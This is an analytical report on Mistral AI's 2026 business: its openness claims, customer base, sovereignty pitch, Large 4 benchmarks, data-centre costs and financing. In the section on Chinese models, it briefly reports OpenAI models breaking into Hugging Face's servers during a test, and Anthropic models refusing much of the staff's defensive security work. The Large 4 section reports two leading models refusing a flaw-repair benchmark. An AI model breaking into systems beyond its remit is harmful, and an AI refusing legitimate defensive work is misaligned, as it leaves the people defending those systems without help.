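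In *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the French site Le Recul objected on 9 October that Mistral was presenting its new flagship as open before anyone could download it. The announcement used "open-weight" six times by the site's count, while Mistral's documentation listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon". Le Recul also noted that the previous model was under Apache 2.0. Mistral released the weights on 29 October, as promised, which answers most of the complaint, but the licence is still more restrictive than the previous model's.

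Mistral had imposed restrictions before. In May 2024 it introduced a licence for non-production use, in a post that also promised to "relentlessly continue" defending openness (Mistral, 2024). A year later it kept the weights of Medium 3 private, although customers could pay to run the model on their own machines. But the weights of Medium 3.5 are public. It is fair to say that Mistral still publishes its most important models but has become more careful about who may profit from them.

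The move into infrastructure fits less well with what Mensch told the deputies in May. He warned that American companies were taking over Europe's supply of electricity and computing power, and said Europe should rely less on the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Ten weeks later he agreed to sell part of Mistral's capacity to one of them. He had also warned that importing models would leave Europe dependent on choices made in the United States and China. By August Mistral was preparing to host a Chinese model. It served the model without modifications, according to Mistral's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026).

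Mistral defends offering outside models by saying that it is extending openness "beyond our own models" and that customers should choose both the model and where it runs. In September it added that supplying models, infrastructure and products together keeps customers from depending on a single vendor's plans or prices. The first argument is reasonable, since a company that uses GLM in a European data centre at least keeps its data there. The second is harder to accept because Mistral wants to sell all three, although open weights make it easier for customers to leave.

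Mistral told AFP that the agreement with Microsoft would help it finance and build Mistral Compute faster. This is consistent with Mensch's testimony that a company can borrow and build sooner than its rivals if it knows who will buy its tokens. He also told the deputies that Europe should start with profitable AI services and work down towards the basic ones, so a move into infrastructure was already part of the plan. Mistral's reply is convincing if Microsoft's money pays for capacity that European customers would not otherwise have had, but if Microsoft takes most of what Mistral builds, Mistral will mainly be renting capacity to the kind of firm it was founded to challenge. Neither company has disclosed how the capacity will be divided.

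## Who buys from Mistral, and why

Microsoft is an unusual customer for Mistral, which makes most of its sales in Europe. Mistral's managers say their customers want AI that no foreign government or supplier can switch off. Banks and armies have good reason to want this, and the reason became much stronger in June 2026, when an American export order made two of Anthropic's models unavailable for nearly three weeks. But it probably explains less of Mistral's growth than the company suggests. Sales grew fastest before the events that people usually cite, and at least a quarter of revenue comes from outside Europe.

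### The customer base

According to The Decoder, Mistral's large corporate customers, which numbered more than 100 in February and more than 125 by September, include ASML, the oil company TotalEnergies and the bank HSBC. The Decoder also lists partnerships with the governments of France, Germany, Luxembourg, Greece and Estonia. In May Mensch gave the deputies a longer list of French customers, including the shipping company CMA CGM, the carmaker Stellantis, the bank BNP Paribas and the national employment service, France Travail. Any of these could be using Mistral across the whole organisation or paying for a trial in one department.

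The regional split is less clear. In February, The Decoder reported that about 60% of revenue came from Europe. In May, Mensch put Europe's share at 75%, including about 30% from France. In August, Nolan wrote that around 40% came from the United States and other non-European clients, which implies about 60% from Europe.

Mensch was probably speaking loosely when he gave the 75% figure in May, or the August figure repeats February's. If both were accurate and current, Europe's share rose from 60% to 75% by May and was back at 60% by August, which would have required sales elsewhere to jump in three months. A surge in European demand could still explain the May figure. If sales elsewhere stayed at $160 million a year, a 75% share for Europe would have put Mistral's total run rate at $640 million by May, ahead of the roughly $560 million it needed on a steady path to its target. At January's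 run rate, a share of 60% to 75% put European sales at $240 million to $300 million a year.

Governments matter less to Mistral's sales than its political profile might suggest. Mensch estimated from memory that public bodies supplied 20% of software revenue, with half of that coming from France, and said Mistral was not trying to raise the public share much. Even if the whole $400 million run rate in January had been software, French public bodies would have been paying only about $40 million a year. Mensch also estimated that public demand makes up nearly half of Europe's GDP, much more than its share of Mistral's software revenue.

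### What some of them have bought

Mistral names its customers much more readily than it discloses what they pay. One exception is CMA CGM. In April 2025 the two companies announced a five-year, €100 million partnership covering AI for CMA CGM's shipping, logistics and media businesses. If spread evenly, that would be €20 million a year, or about $24 million at the January exchange rate. This is equivalent to 6% of Mistral's January run rate and six times what the average large customer may have been spending.

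In December 2025, HSBC announced a multi-year agreement to run Mistral's commercial models on its own systems, but did not disclose the price. Hosting the models itself lets the bank keep using them if Mistral has problems.

ASML's project with Mistral was at an early stage in May 2026, when Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) reported that ASML "has started working with us" on engineering problems. ASML had invested in the company eight months earlier. The work includes improving the design of high-performance parts and building surrogate models, which quickly approximate the results of slow physics simulations. The stated aim was to show that AI can be valuable in this setting, which sounds more like a set of trials than a large rollout.

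The same announcement describes broader work for Airbus, from initial aircraft design to onboard systems, across its commercial, helicopter, defence and space businesses. Mistral is also helping to build models for BMW that reason about engineering data, for uses such as crash simulation. The announcement gives no price for any of these projects, and its only indication of how long they will last is that the Airbus partnership will support "the next decade of innovation".

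Luxembourg's government seems to have gone furthest in adopting Mistral's technology. Mensch told the deputies that Mistral had "significant" framework contracts there and was deploying its technology in the central administration. He said it did nothing on that scale in France, where its public work is mostly with the Caisse des dépôts, a state-owned financial institution, and the armed forces. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement to deploy Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Ostrovsky (2026), in *Mistral*, calls it one of Europe's first major sovereign AI procurements. Such agreements normally set the terms for a public body's orders, so the agreement alone doesn't show how much the ministry will spend.

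Some of these customers also own part of Mistral. ASML led its 2025 funding round, and CMA CGM bought shares in 2023. Mistral listed BNP Paribas's corporate and investment bank as an existing shareholder taking part in its September 2026 round, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg as a new one. Shareholders have a reason to buy that other customers lack, because Mistral's growth raises the value of their stakes, so their contracts are weaker evidence of demand than HSBC's. They may also have invested because they had tried the products and liked them. Mistral does not appear to have disclosed how much of its revenue comes from shareholders.

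### The fear of being cut off

Digital sovereignty means control over one's own data, models and computing, without dependence on a foreign supplier or government. Mensch told the deputies not to confuse it with isolation. He argued that Europe would gain bargaining power by making some of its own digital services and exporting some, because if it imports them all from the United States, it has nothing to withhold in a dispute.

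The EU buys more than 80% of its digital services from foreign providers, most of them American, according to The Decoder. Mensch made a stronger claim in May, when he applied the 80% figure to imports from the hyperscalers alone.

The January dispute over Greenland made this dependence look dangerous. President Trump was demanding the territory from Denmark, a NATO ally, and had threatened tariffs on European countries that objected. Supporters of sovereignty reasoned that a president who pressured allies this way could also restrict the software that their banks, ministries and armies use. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, warned at Davos that other countries could use Europe's reliance on a few foreign suppliers as a weapon.

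Mensch sees the greatest risk in defence. He told the deputies that armies now use AI to gather intelligence and make decisions on the battlefield, so a country that imports the technology may have its supplier refuse to provide it. He also said it was unthinkable for Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities, to scan the French army's code.

A month later the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Mythos, which European firms and governments had been trying to obtain so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The order forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). "It's been a validation of what we've been warning our customers about," Mensch told Nolan in August. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, said in the same article that "business continuity"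 was the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries. He also said that nobody can cut off access to a model once its weights are public. This is true for a customer that has downloaded the weights and has machines to run them on, but it would still need someone to supply the next version.

The June episode shows that a cut-off is a real risk, but it is much harder to show that fear of one has produced Mistral's sales, because nearly all the testimony comes from Mistral. The timing doesn't fit well either. Mistral's fastest known growth came between January and September 2025, before the Greenland dispute peaked, and growth then appears to have slowed over the winter. But European buyers may have been worried since Trump returned to office in January 2025. Large contracts also take months to negotiate, so orders prompted by Greenland or the June cut-off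 could have arrived after Mistral's last published revenue figure.

Customers outside Europe must have other reasons, or at least a different version of this one. *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?*, a June opinion piece in Le Monde Informatique, suggests that companies will eventually expect the same security, predictability and control from AI as from their other software. Those qualities would appeal to an American insurer as much as to a French one. The argument is sensible, but the columnist isn't fully detached. Brian Hall once hired the columnist at Amazon's cloud business, and the columnist had barely thought about Mistral for a year until Hall became its head of marketing.

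### How independent Mistral is

Mensch asked the deputies whether Europe could compete without depending on non-European companies, and answered, "obviously not".

He had made a bolder claim to the Financial Times in February, saying Mistral offered models, software and computing fully independent of American companies. The Decoder noted that some of Mistral's services still ran on American hyperscalers' servers. Both statements can be true, since the same model can be available in several places. When Mistral launched Large 4 in October, it promised a European version that it would operate end to end, under European law and without relying on other digital service providers. Customers have to choose that version, or run the model themselves, to get the independence Mistral advertises.

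Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's director of public affairs, told the parliamentary hearing that a cloud service should count as sovereign only if no foreign entity controls the company and the data never falls under foreign jurisdiction. She also mentioned the Cloud Act, an American law that lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. A Mistral model rented through Microsoft's cloud would fail this test, even though the model is European.

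Mistral also depends on American chips. It trained Large 4 on Nvidia processors, and in June Gerut (2026) reported in *‘Getting control where we can’* that most of the chips for Europe's sovereign AI come from the United States. Depending on Nvidia is less dangerous for a customer than depending on a model that runs only in America. If Washington blocked chip exports, the servers already in Mistral's data centres would presumably keep working, whereas an order against a closed model can stop a customer's work the same day. Over a few years, though, a chip ban could do more damage, because Mistral couldn't expand or replace its machines.

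Chinese models are a harder problem for Mistral's sales pitch. In July, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with two of Anthropic's models, but these refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, so the staff switched to an open model from China's Z.ai, according to Nolan. This is a strong argument for open weights, but Hugging Face didn't need a European model to benefit from them. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) makes the general point that openness alone no longer sets Mistral apart because Chinese competition is so strong.

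Stock answered that Beijing might restrict exports of Chinese models and that a developer could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. The concern about leaks is reasonable, particularly for a model that acts inside a company's systems. The concern about exports is weaker because, by his own argument, nobody can withdraw weights that are already public. Mistral was also offering a Z.ai model to customers by then.

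### Mistral Large 4

Control is worth much less to a customer if the model is much worse than its competitors. This was a serious weakness for Mistral before October. Nolan wrote in August that its models were not competitive with the best American systems, or even with some Chinese ones.

Large 4 was a big improvement. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors in its own European data centres, which took about two months according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). The training data covered more than 160 languages, including every official EU language. According to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), the model contains 128 groups of parameters called "experts" and sends each token through four of them, plus one that it always uses. Only about 49 billion of its trillion parameters are therefore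 active at a time. Large 4 reads text and images and can handle up to a million tokens at once.

*Mistral*, a page by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives Large 4 a score of 26 on the firm's general index, compared with 5 for Medium 3.5. Maier ranks Large 4 tenth of the 23 models in a comparison based on that index, and calls it the strongest open-weight model from outside China. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that the October preview scored 38 on an older version of the index, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The same preview scores 25 on the current version, which uses a different scale, so the lower score for Large 4 doesn't mean the model got worse.

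Large 4's best results are in programming. The table shows the scores Mistral published with the weights on 29 October, and the highest score by a Chinese model in each of the company's comparisons.

| Test | What it measures | Large 4 | Best Chinese model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | coding work in a command-line terminal | 41% | GLM-5.3, 40% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | whether a project's maintainer would accept the code | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.3% |
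| Coding Agent Index | complete software tasks | 48% | GLM-5.3, about the same |
| Cyber Index | finding, reproducing and fixing security flaws | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 57% |

The leads on the first two tests are too small to mean much, but Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3 on the Coding Agent Index. That is a bigger advantage than one percentage point of accuracy for a customer who pays by the token.

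Stock called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's own chart contradicts that claim. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro also beat it there, with 56%. Mistral's case rests partly on a single test, in which a model has to reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it. The preview scored 82%, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task. Maier points out that the test therefore partly measures refusal policy. The result doesn't make Large 4 the more skilful model, but its willingness to do the task is still a practical advantage, because a security team in the middle of an attack may not care why a model won't help.

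Large 4 is well behind the leading American models. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench, nearly 20 points higher than Large 4. When the data company Surge ran blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 64% of the time, but preferred it to Claude Opus 5.5 only 22% of the time. Mensch says programming is the leading use of AI, so Mistral clearly trails in the largest part of the market.

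Cost was another weakness at launch. According to Nolan, Artificial Analysis found that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability, and LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) called running cost its biggest flaw. The final version used 30% fewer output tokens on Terminal-Bench, and Artificial Analysis measured an average of 20 minutes per task, down from almost 40. Savings of that size would narrow the cost gap but not close it.

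### Catching up within months

According to Journal du Net, Mensch said on 8 October that Mistral was only a few months from catching the American leaders. He added that the company had trained Large 4 with far more computing power than its earlier models and would become much better at mathematics in the coming months.

Mistral's progress over the next three weeks gives him some support. Further reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, raised its Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41%. If Mistral could keep adding 13 points every three weeks, it would pass Mythos 5.1's score in about five weeks. But the extra training raised its score on the general index by only one point, from 25 to 26. Mistral seems to have found an effective way to improve at coding tasks that a computer can check, which is commercially useful but is not the same as catching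 up overall.

The American companies are also improving, and they have more equipment. Stock said Mistral had trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". He meant this as evidence of efficiency, and it is, but it also means that competitors can run many more experiments at once. Mistral might match them on particular tasks in early 2027, but it seems unlikely to match them on every task by then.

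Mensch can't easily settle for less than frontier AI, because later in October he warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on it, according to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Customers may not need the best model for many tasks, such as sorting documents or answering routine questions. But for programming and cyberdefence, where a better model can save a lot of expensive work, companies will be tempted to keep paying an American supplier and use Mistral as a backup.

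### Slow buyers in a divided market

Mensch complained to the deputies that the European market was developing "a bit too slowly" because companies did not yet realise how much AI they would use. Mistral needs committed buyers before it can build, whereas its American competitors can afford to build before orders arrive.

Mensch also described Europe as an expensive market to sell to, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale. He said it has about sixty telecoms operators while the United States has three, so each American operator has around twenty times the budget. An American start-up can sell to other start-ups, then to a few huge companies at home, and be large before it enters Europe, while a European one has to deal with about twenty languages and 27 sets of rules. Mensch said he had signed hundreds of documents and opened dozens of bank accounts to set up in about ten European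 countries.

Mensch's account of demand was not entirely consistent. He told the hearing that Mistral faced a demand problem, but when a deputy later asked whether AI was a bubble, he replied that the problem was supply, and that many customers were coming to Mistral because they needed more tokens than they had planned. Most likely, existing customers were using more than expected while potential ones were still unwilling to commit years ahead. Mensch and Herblin-Stoop also had a reason to stress how weak the market was, because he wanted public bodies to direct more of their spending to European technology and she supported a preference for European suppliers in public contracts.

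The shortage of tokens may matter more to the December target than the slow buyers do. A new customer can take months to sign, but an existing customer that has run out of capacity can spend more as soon as Mistral has the machines to serve it.

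## The billion euros for chips and data centres

Mistral planned to spend about €1 billion in 2026 on the machines it was short of. By Mensch's figures, that covers the five-year cost of around 24 megawatts of computing, which could bring in about $480 million a year if customers bought all of it. Most of that revenue would arrive after 2026. Mensch also expects a gross margin near 50%, so about half of the revenue would remain after the direct costs of the service. This looks optimistic because it leaves little room for idle machines or falling prices.

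### What Mistral buys and what it rents

Mensch told the deputies that Mistral buys servers and connects them inside a building, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale. Other companies provide the building, the transformers and the cooling. The billion euros therefore goes mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run models, and on the servers that hold them and the network that links them.

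Data centre companies measure capacity in megawatts because the electricity supply limits how many chips a building can run. Mensch counts 2 kilowatts per GPU, so a megawatt powers about 500 GPUs.

Training and inference need different kinds of site. In a training run, thousands of GPUs work on the same calculation and constantly exchange results, so they have to be close together. In inference, customers' requests are independent of one another, so a company can spread them over many buildings. Mensch said several sites of 100 megawatts would do for most purposes, although a single site of 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) is cheaper per megawatt and can hold bigger training clusters.

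### The sites

| Site | Power | Published cost | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris | 40 to 44 MW | $830 million loan for 13,800 GPUs | second quarter of 2026 |
| Les Ulis, south of Paris | 10 MW | none | third quarter of 2026 |
| Borlänge, Sweden | 23 to 25 MW | €1.2 billion | 2027 |
| Unnamed site in France | 80 MW | none | 2027 |
| Campus IA, Fouju | 1,400 to 1,600 MW, partly for Mistral | 35 billion or more, nearly all from others | none |

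Mistral's main site is **Bruyères-le-Châtel**. Eclairion, a data centre company, owns the building and agreed in February 2025 to host Mistral's training cluster there for several years, according to Data Center Map's *Eclairion Bruyères-le-Châtel*. When Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026, Desmarais (2026) reported that the money would pay for a new data centre. Linklaters describes the loan's purpose more narrowly, as installing, operating and maintaining 13,800 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. Mensch told the deputies that Mistral owned the largest computing cluster in France.

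The number of chips there is uncertain. NVIDIA says Mistral's first deployment is already running, with 18,000 GB200 systems, the generation before the GB300. At 2 kilowatts each, 18,000 GPUs would need 36 megawatts and another 13,800 would need 28, far more than 44 in total. The two figures most likely overlap, perhaps because Mistral replaced part of its original order with newer chips.

**Les Ulis** is much smaller, but it is intended for inference, so it should bring in revenue more directly. W.Media reported in *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) that the site is due to be fully operational in the third quarter of 2026. Two weeks after that report, Režić wrote in *Mistral AI širi AI infrastrukturu s Digital Realty* (2026) that the data centre company Digital Realty would host a 10-megawatt Mistral cluster on its Paris South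 campus. This is probably the same project, since the size and area match.

It is unclear whether Les Ulis opened on time. On 8 September, *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (Mealha, 2026) listed one site running near Paris and another under construction in Sweden. Les Ulis may have been late, or the article may have left it out.

**Borlänge** has the clearest price. EcoDataCenter (2026), the Swedish company that will host Mistral there, announced a "strategic, long-term investment of €1.2 billion" covering data centres and computing equipment. Mistral will lease the capacity, according to BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026). heise's *European AI Autonomy* puts the initial power at 23 megawatts. In May, Mensch gave the figure as 25 megawatts and spoke as if the site already existed.

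The 80-megawatt project would be nearly twice the size of the Bruyères-le-Châtel data centre. Mensch mentioned it once at the hearing, as a plan for France "next year", and gave no location or cost.

**Campus IA** is bigger than everything else combined, but little of it is Mistral's. Arnaud Saint-Martin, the deputy whose constituency includes the site, said that MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, had put in 35 billion. Mensch called Mistral's role "very minor" and its stake tiny. Part of the campus will supply Mistral with capacity, and another part will serve the hyperscalers. In May the public inquiry was still under way and archaeologists were digging in the fields, so the campus could not have added to Mistral's sales in 2026.

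### From 44 megawatts to a gigawatt

Mistral wants 200 megawatts of data centre capacity by the end of 2027, according to RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres*. The four sites where Mistral's capacity is known add up to about 158 megawatts. The other 40 or so could come from the chips Mistral is adding for its deal with Microsoft, or from a site it has not announced.

The larger target has already changed. On 12 May Mensch said under oath that Mistral aimed to have 1 gigawatt by 2029, and at another point in the hearing he said 2028 or 2029. On 28 May RTÉ reported 2030. In August Mistral wrote "up to 1 GW of capacity by 2030". A one-year delay is minor for a project this size, but "up to" would also allow for much less than 1 gigawatt.

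Mensch said in September that the computing Mistral owns was "going to grow around 100% in the next five years", which is ambiguous. If he meant that it would double over the five years, Mistral would have less than 100 megawatts in 2031 and would miss both targets. If he meant that it would double every year, it would pass 1 gigawatt within five years. He may also have meant that Mistral would own 100% of the computing it uses, since he had just said that the long-term plan was to rely fully on capacity it builds itself.

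Mistral's published budget covers only part of this. RTÉ describes a €4 billion investment programme. At Mensch's estimate of $50 million per megawatt, which the next part explains, €4 billion pays for a little over 90 megawatts, less than half of the 2027 target. The programme may leave out running costs, or Mistral may expect customers and partners to pay for the rest. A full gigawatt would cost $50 billion, about twice investors' valuation of the company in September.

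### What a megawatt costs and earns

Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy who led the questioning, asked Mensch what it costs to produce a token. He answered in gigawatts instead. A company has to invest $50 billion over five years for 1 gigawatt, or about $10 billion a year, and can sell about $20 billion of tokens a year from it. (The record has him say "20 billion tokens", an obvious slip, since at the prices he quoted those would sell for no more than €60,000.) His gross margin follows directly:

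($20 billion − $10 billion) / $20 billion = 50%

On these figures, each megawatt costs $10 million a year and brings in $20 million. Mistral would therefore need 50 fully sold megawatts to earn $1 billion a year from hosted models. At January's exchange rate, €1 billion is $1.2 billion, enough to pay for 24 megawatts over five years. Spending that much would bring in $480 million a year, and the revenue should continue for several years.

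Most of Mistral's customers run the models on their own systems. The licences and engineering projects they buy use little of Mistral's capacity, so the company does not need $1 billion of hosted revenue to reach its target. If hosted services supplied half of a $1 billion run rate, 25 megawatts would be enough, again assuming that customers used all of that capacity.

The Swedish project in Borlänge is a useful check on Mensch's cost figure, because its price and power are both public. BeBeez converts the €1.2 billion budget to $1.42 billion, which is $57 million per megawatt if the site has 25 megawatts and $62 million if it has 23. That is 14% to 23% more than Mensch's figure. The difference is not alarming, because Mensch was describing a gigawatt, which brings savings from scale, and the Swedish budget may include room for later expansion. If the budget does cover five years of costs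 for 23 to 25 megawatts, the project's gross margin would be 38% to 43%.

The Paris loan, by contrast, comes to about $60,000 per GPU, or $30 million per megawatt, well below Mensch's $50 million. The banks may have financed only part of the equipment, and the loan probably excludes most of the rent and electricity. If the loan covers roughly the full price of the hardware, €1 billion could equip about 40 megawatts immediately, and Mistral would pay the remaining $20 million per megawatt over the following years.

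Mensch put electricity at about 10% of the total cost of a token, but did not say whether his $50 billion includes it. If it does not, the yearly cost per gigawatt rises to $11.1 billion and the margin falls to 44%. Either way, the price of power matters less than the price of the equipment, which makes up most of the cost. Mistral has to pay for the equipment whether or not anyone uses it.

### Two different revenue figures

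A more serious problem is that Mensch's main calculation doesn't match another estimate he gave at the same hearing. He estimated that a programmer could use €10,000 of tokens a year, and equated that sum with about 1 kilowatt of computing, or half a GPU. That is €10 million per megawatt, or $12 million at January's exchange rate, compared with the $20 million in his main calculation.

He then multiplied by 400 million Europeans and arrived at €8 trillion a year. But 400 million times €10,000 is €4 trillion. To reach €8 trillion, each person would have to pay €20,000, which would roughly match his revenue per gigawatt.

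The figures are easiest to reconcile if €10,000 is what a kilowatt costs the supplier, since Mensch's main calculation puts that cost at $10,000. The customer would then pay about twice as much. But Mensch said a customer could use €10,000 to rent half a GPU or generate 10 million tokens a day, which would make it the selling price. In that case, Mistral's gross margin would be about 17%, and $1 billion of hosted revenue would require 83 megawatts instead of 50.

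Both prices could also be right for different products. A customer who rents bare machines and brings its own model should pay less per megawatt than one who buys tokens, because Mistral contributes less. Large sales of capacity to companies such as Microsoft could therefore raise revenue quickly while lowering the average margin.

### How well the margin holds up

The table shows how Mensch's figures change when one or two assumptions are changed at a time. Amounts are in millions of dollars per megawatt over the life of the equipment, which is five years unless otherwise stated.

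| Case | Revenue | Cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mensch's figures | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Swedish cost | 100 | 57 to 62 | 38% to 43% |
| Customers buy 80% of capacity | 80 | 50 | 38% |
| Customers buy half of capacity | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| Revenue per megawatt falls 20% a year | 67 | 50 | 26% |
| Customers buy 80%, and revenue per megawatt falls 20% a year | 54 | 50 | 7% |
| Chips earn for only three years | 60 | 42 | 30% |
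| €10,000 per kilowatt a year | 60 | 50 | 17% |

#### Idle machines

Nearly all the costs are fixed, so each unsold hour reduces profit by almost the full price of that hour. Mistral is more exposed to this than a supplier with customers around the world, because most of its sales are in Europe, where people work at roughly the same times. If its machines were busy for ten hours each weekday and idle otherwise, they would be in use for 50 of the week's 168 hours, or 30%. Revenue would be $6 million per megawatt a year, well below the $10 million cost.

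A company that develops its own models can use the quiet hours itself. During the day, many servers run copies of a model to answer customers' requests. As requests fall in the evening, scheduling software shuts down some of those copies and gives the machines to researchers, who run experiments or train a new model on practice tasks. In the morning, the research jobs save their progress and the servers load the customers' model again. Mistral can also run some of its half-price batch work overnight, because those customers have agreed to wait.

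The arrangement suits reinforcement learning better than the main training run for a large model. Reinforcement learning consists largely of a model generating attempts at a task, which is close to ordinary inference and easy to pause. The main run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks. Large 4's took about two months, and stopping every morning would have made it much longer. Sharing chips also depends on the site. Les Ulis is for inference, while Linklaters describes Bruyères-le-Châtel as serving both training and inference. Mistral does not appear to have published how much it shares chips in this way or how busy they are.

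Night-time training saves Mistral from buying a second set of machines, but it brings in no revenue. It can make the gross margin look better, because accountants usually count computing for research as a research cost rather than a cost of serving customers. This accounting doesn't change the company's total spending.

#### Capacity for training

Mensch said that Mistral needs "dozens of megawatts" to train models. Taken literally, this is a large share of the roughly 54 megawatts it had in 2026 at Bruyères-le-Châtel and Les Ulis. At $20 million a year per megawatt, selling all 54 would bring in about $1.1 billion a year. If training took 20 megawatts, the remaining 34 could bring in $680 million, and if it took 30, the remaining 24 could bring in $480 million.

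Large 4's main cluster used only 10 megawatts, so Mistral can produce a competitive open model without using the whole site. Catching up with the American companies would take more power, and Mistral can't sell the power its researchers use during the day. Choosing between research and sales is awkward because the company has promised both a revenue target for December and a rapid improvement in its models.

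#### Token prices

Revenue per megawatt depends on how many tokens the machines generate and the price of each. A lower price does not reduce revenue if the same machines generate proportionally more tokens, and better software or a more efficient model can increase their output.

Mensch's example shows how sensitive the result is. He said that 1 kilowatt generates about 10 million tokens a day. At the €3 per million that he quoted for output, this brings in €30 a day, or about €11 million a year per megawatt. At Large 4's output price of $2.10, it brings in $7.7 million, less than the $10 million cost. Large 4 may still cover that cost, because customers also pay for input and the model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, so it may generate far more than 10 million tokens a day per kilowatt. At its current price, it probably has to generate more than 10 million to break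 even.

If revenue per megawatt fell by about 35% a year, the equipment would only just earn back its cost in five years. Competition could push prices down that fast, especially as rivals install newer chips that produce more tokens from the same electricity. Large 4's licence offers some protection, but other cloud companies can host Chinese models of similar quality. Mistral has both raised and lowered its prices, and Mensch told the deputies that suppliers could raise prices and margins once they had captured the market.

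#### The life of a chip

Mensch's calculation assumes the equipment earns money for five years. A GPU can keep working for longer, but it stops being worth the electricity and floor space once newer ones do the same job for much less. The three-year case in the table assumes Mistral pays $30 million per megawatt for hardware at the start and $4 million a year to run it. Under the same assumptions, a seven-year life would raise the gross margin to 59%.

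Long contracts reduce these risks. In August, ASML, CMA CGM, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consulting firm Capgemini and the Caisse des dépôts committed to buy Mistral's future capacity. According to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026), Lacroix told European Business Magazine that the commitments last around five years with no early exit. Mensch's calculation also covers five years. If these customers have agreed to fixed prices, they bear the risk that tokens become cheaper, and Mistral can count on selling that part of its capacity even if they barely use it. Stanciuc points out that the buyers also accept the risk that Mistral delivers late, since almost none of the planned gigawatt exists. Neither the amount of capacity they committed to buy nor the price appears to be public.

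When Chatelain asked Mensch about a possible bubble, he said that a company investing $50 billion in a gigawatt has to get $100 billion back, and that its customers have to gain $200 billion of value. He added that the industry had "not completely" reached that balance. His 50% figure is therefore better understood as a goal for a large, busy supplier than as Mistral's margin in 2026, which the company does not appear to have published.

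### What Mistral spent in 2026, and when it pays off

Mistral does not appear to have reported how much it has spent on equipment in 2026, but a rough estimate is possible. The Paris loan is worth about €700 million. If Mistral filled 10 megawatts at Les Ulis with 5,000 GPUs at the same $60,000 each, they would cost another $300 million, or about €250 million. The total is about €950 million, close to what Mensch forecast at Davos.

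The match could easily be a coincidence. Mistral may have paid for some of the Paris chips in 2025, and it may lease the ones at Les Ulis. Either would lower the total. But the estimate leaves out any payments for Borlänge, the 80-megawatt project or the new chips for the Microsoft deal, so the total could be well over a billion.

In May Mensch told the deputies that Mistral was devoting €1 billion to research and development this year. This probably overlaps with the billion for chips and data centres. Mistral has about a thousand employees, and even if they all worked in research and cost €200,000 each, they would account for only €200 million. Most of the rest must be computing, which could include Mistral's own chips as well as rented ones. If the two sums were entirely separate, Mistral would be spending around €2 billion in a year when its recognised revenue is likely to be between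 €500 million and €600 million, assuming it reaches its December target.

Most of the new equipment cannot have earned much in 2026. Bruyères-le-Châtel was due to start in the second quarter, and Mistral does much of its training there. Borlänge and the 80-megawatt site are not due until 2027, so they add nothing to recognised revenue before that year, though they could eventually bring in up to $2.1 billion a year.

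Les Ulis is the investment most likely to affect the forecast. If it was fully running and sold by December, its 10 megawatts would add $200 million to Mistral's run rate, a third of the $600 million the company needed to add during the year. At the lower price of €10,000 per kilowatt, it would add $120 million. It would add much less to recognised revenue, at most $50 million by New Year even if it had opened on 1 October with every machine sold.

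The cost also falls mostly on later years. If Mistral spread the cost of €1 billion of equipment evenly over five years and started using it in July on average, it would record a charge of €100 million in 2026, €200 million in each of the next four years and €100 million in 2031.

Mensch bought so far ahead of sales partly because he expected a shortage of electricity. He told the deputies that France had an average surplus of nearly 9 gigawatts, and that companies with enough money would take it within two years, whatever the demand for AI. After that, anyone wanting more would have to wait for new power stations. Building early reduces a supplier's risk of having customers but no power to serve them, though it has to pay for its machines while it looks for buyers.

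## How Mistral pays for its spending

In 2026 Mistral probably needed between €850 million and €1.65 billion more than its customers paid it. Most of that came from shareholders, who invested €1.7 billion in September 2025 and €3 billion a year later. Between those two investments, seven banks lent Mistral about €700 million. This is more than enough for 2026, but far too little for the gigawatt of computing capacity that Mensch wants by about 2030. Mistral will have to borrow much more to build that, and banks will want to know who is going to use the machines.

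### The gap in 2026

Mensch gave two budgets for the year, €1 billion for capital expenditure and €1 billion for research and development. They almost certainly overlap, but he did not say how he counted, so the size of the overlap is a guess. If about €200 million of the research budget went on pay and the rest on new equipment, the overlap would be €800 million.

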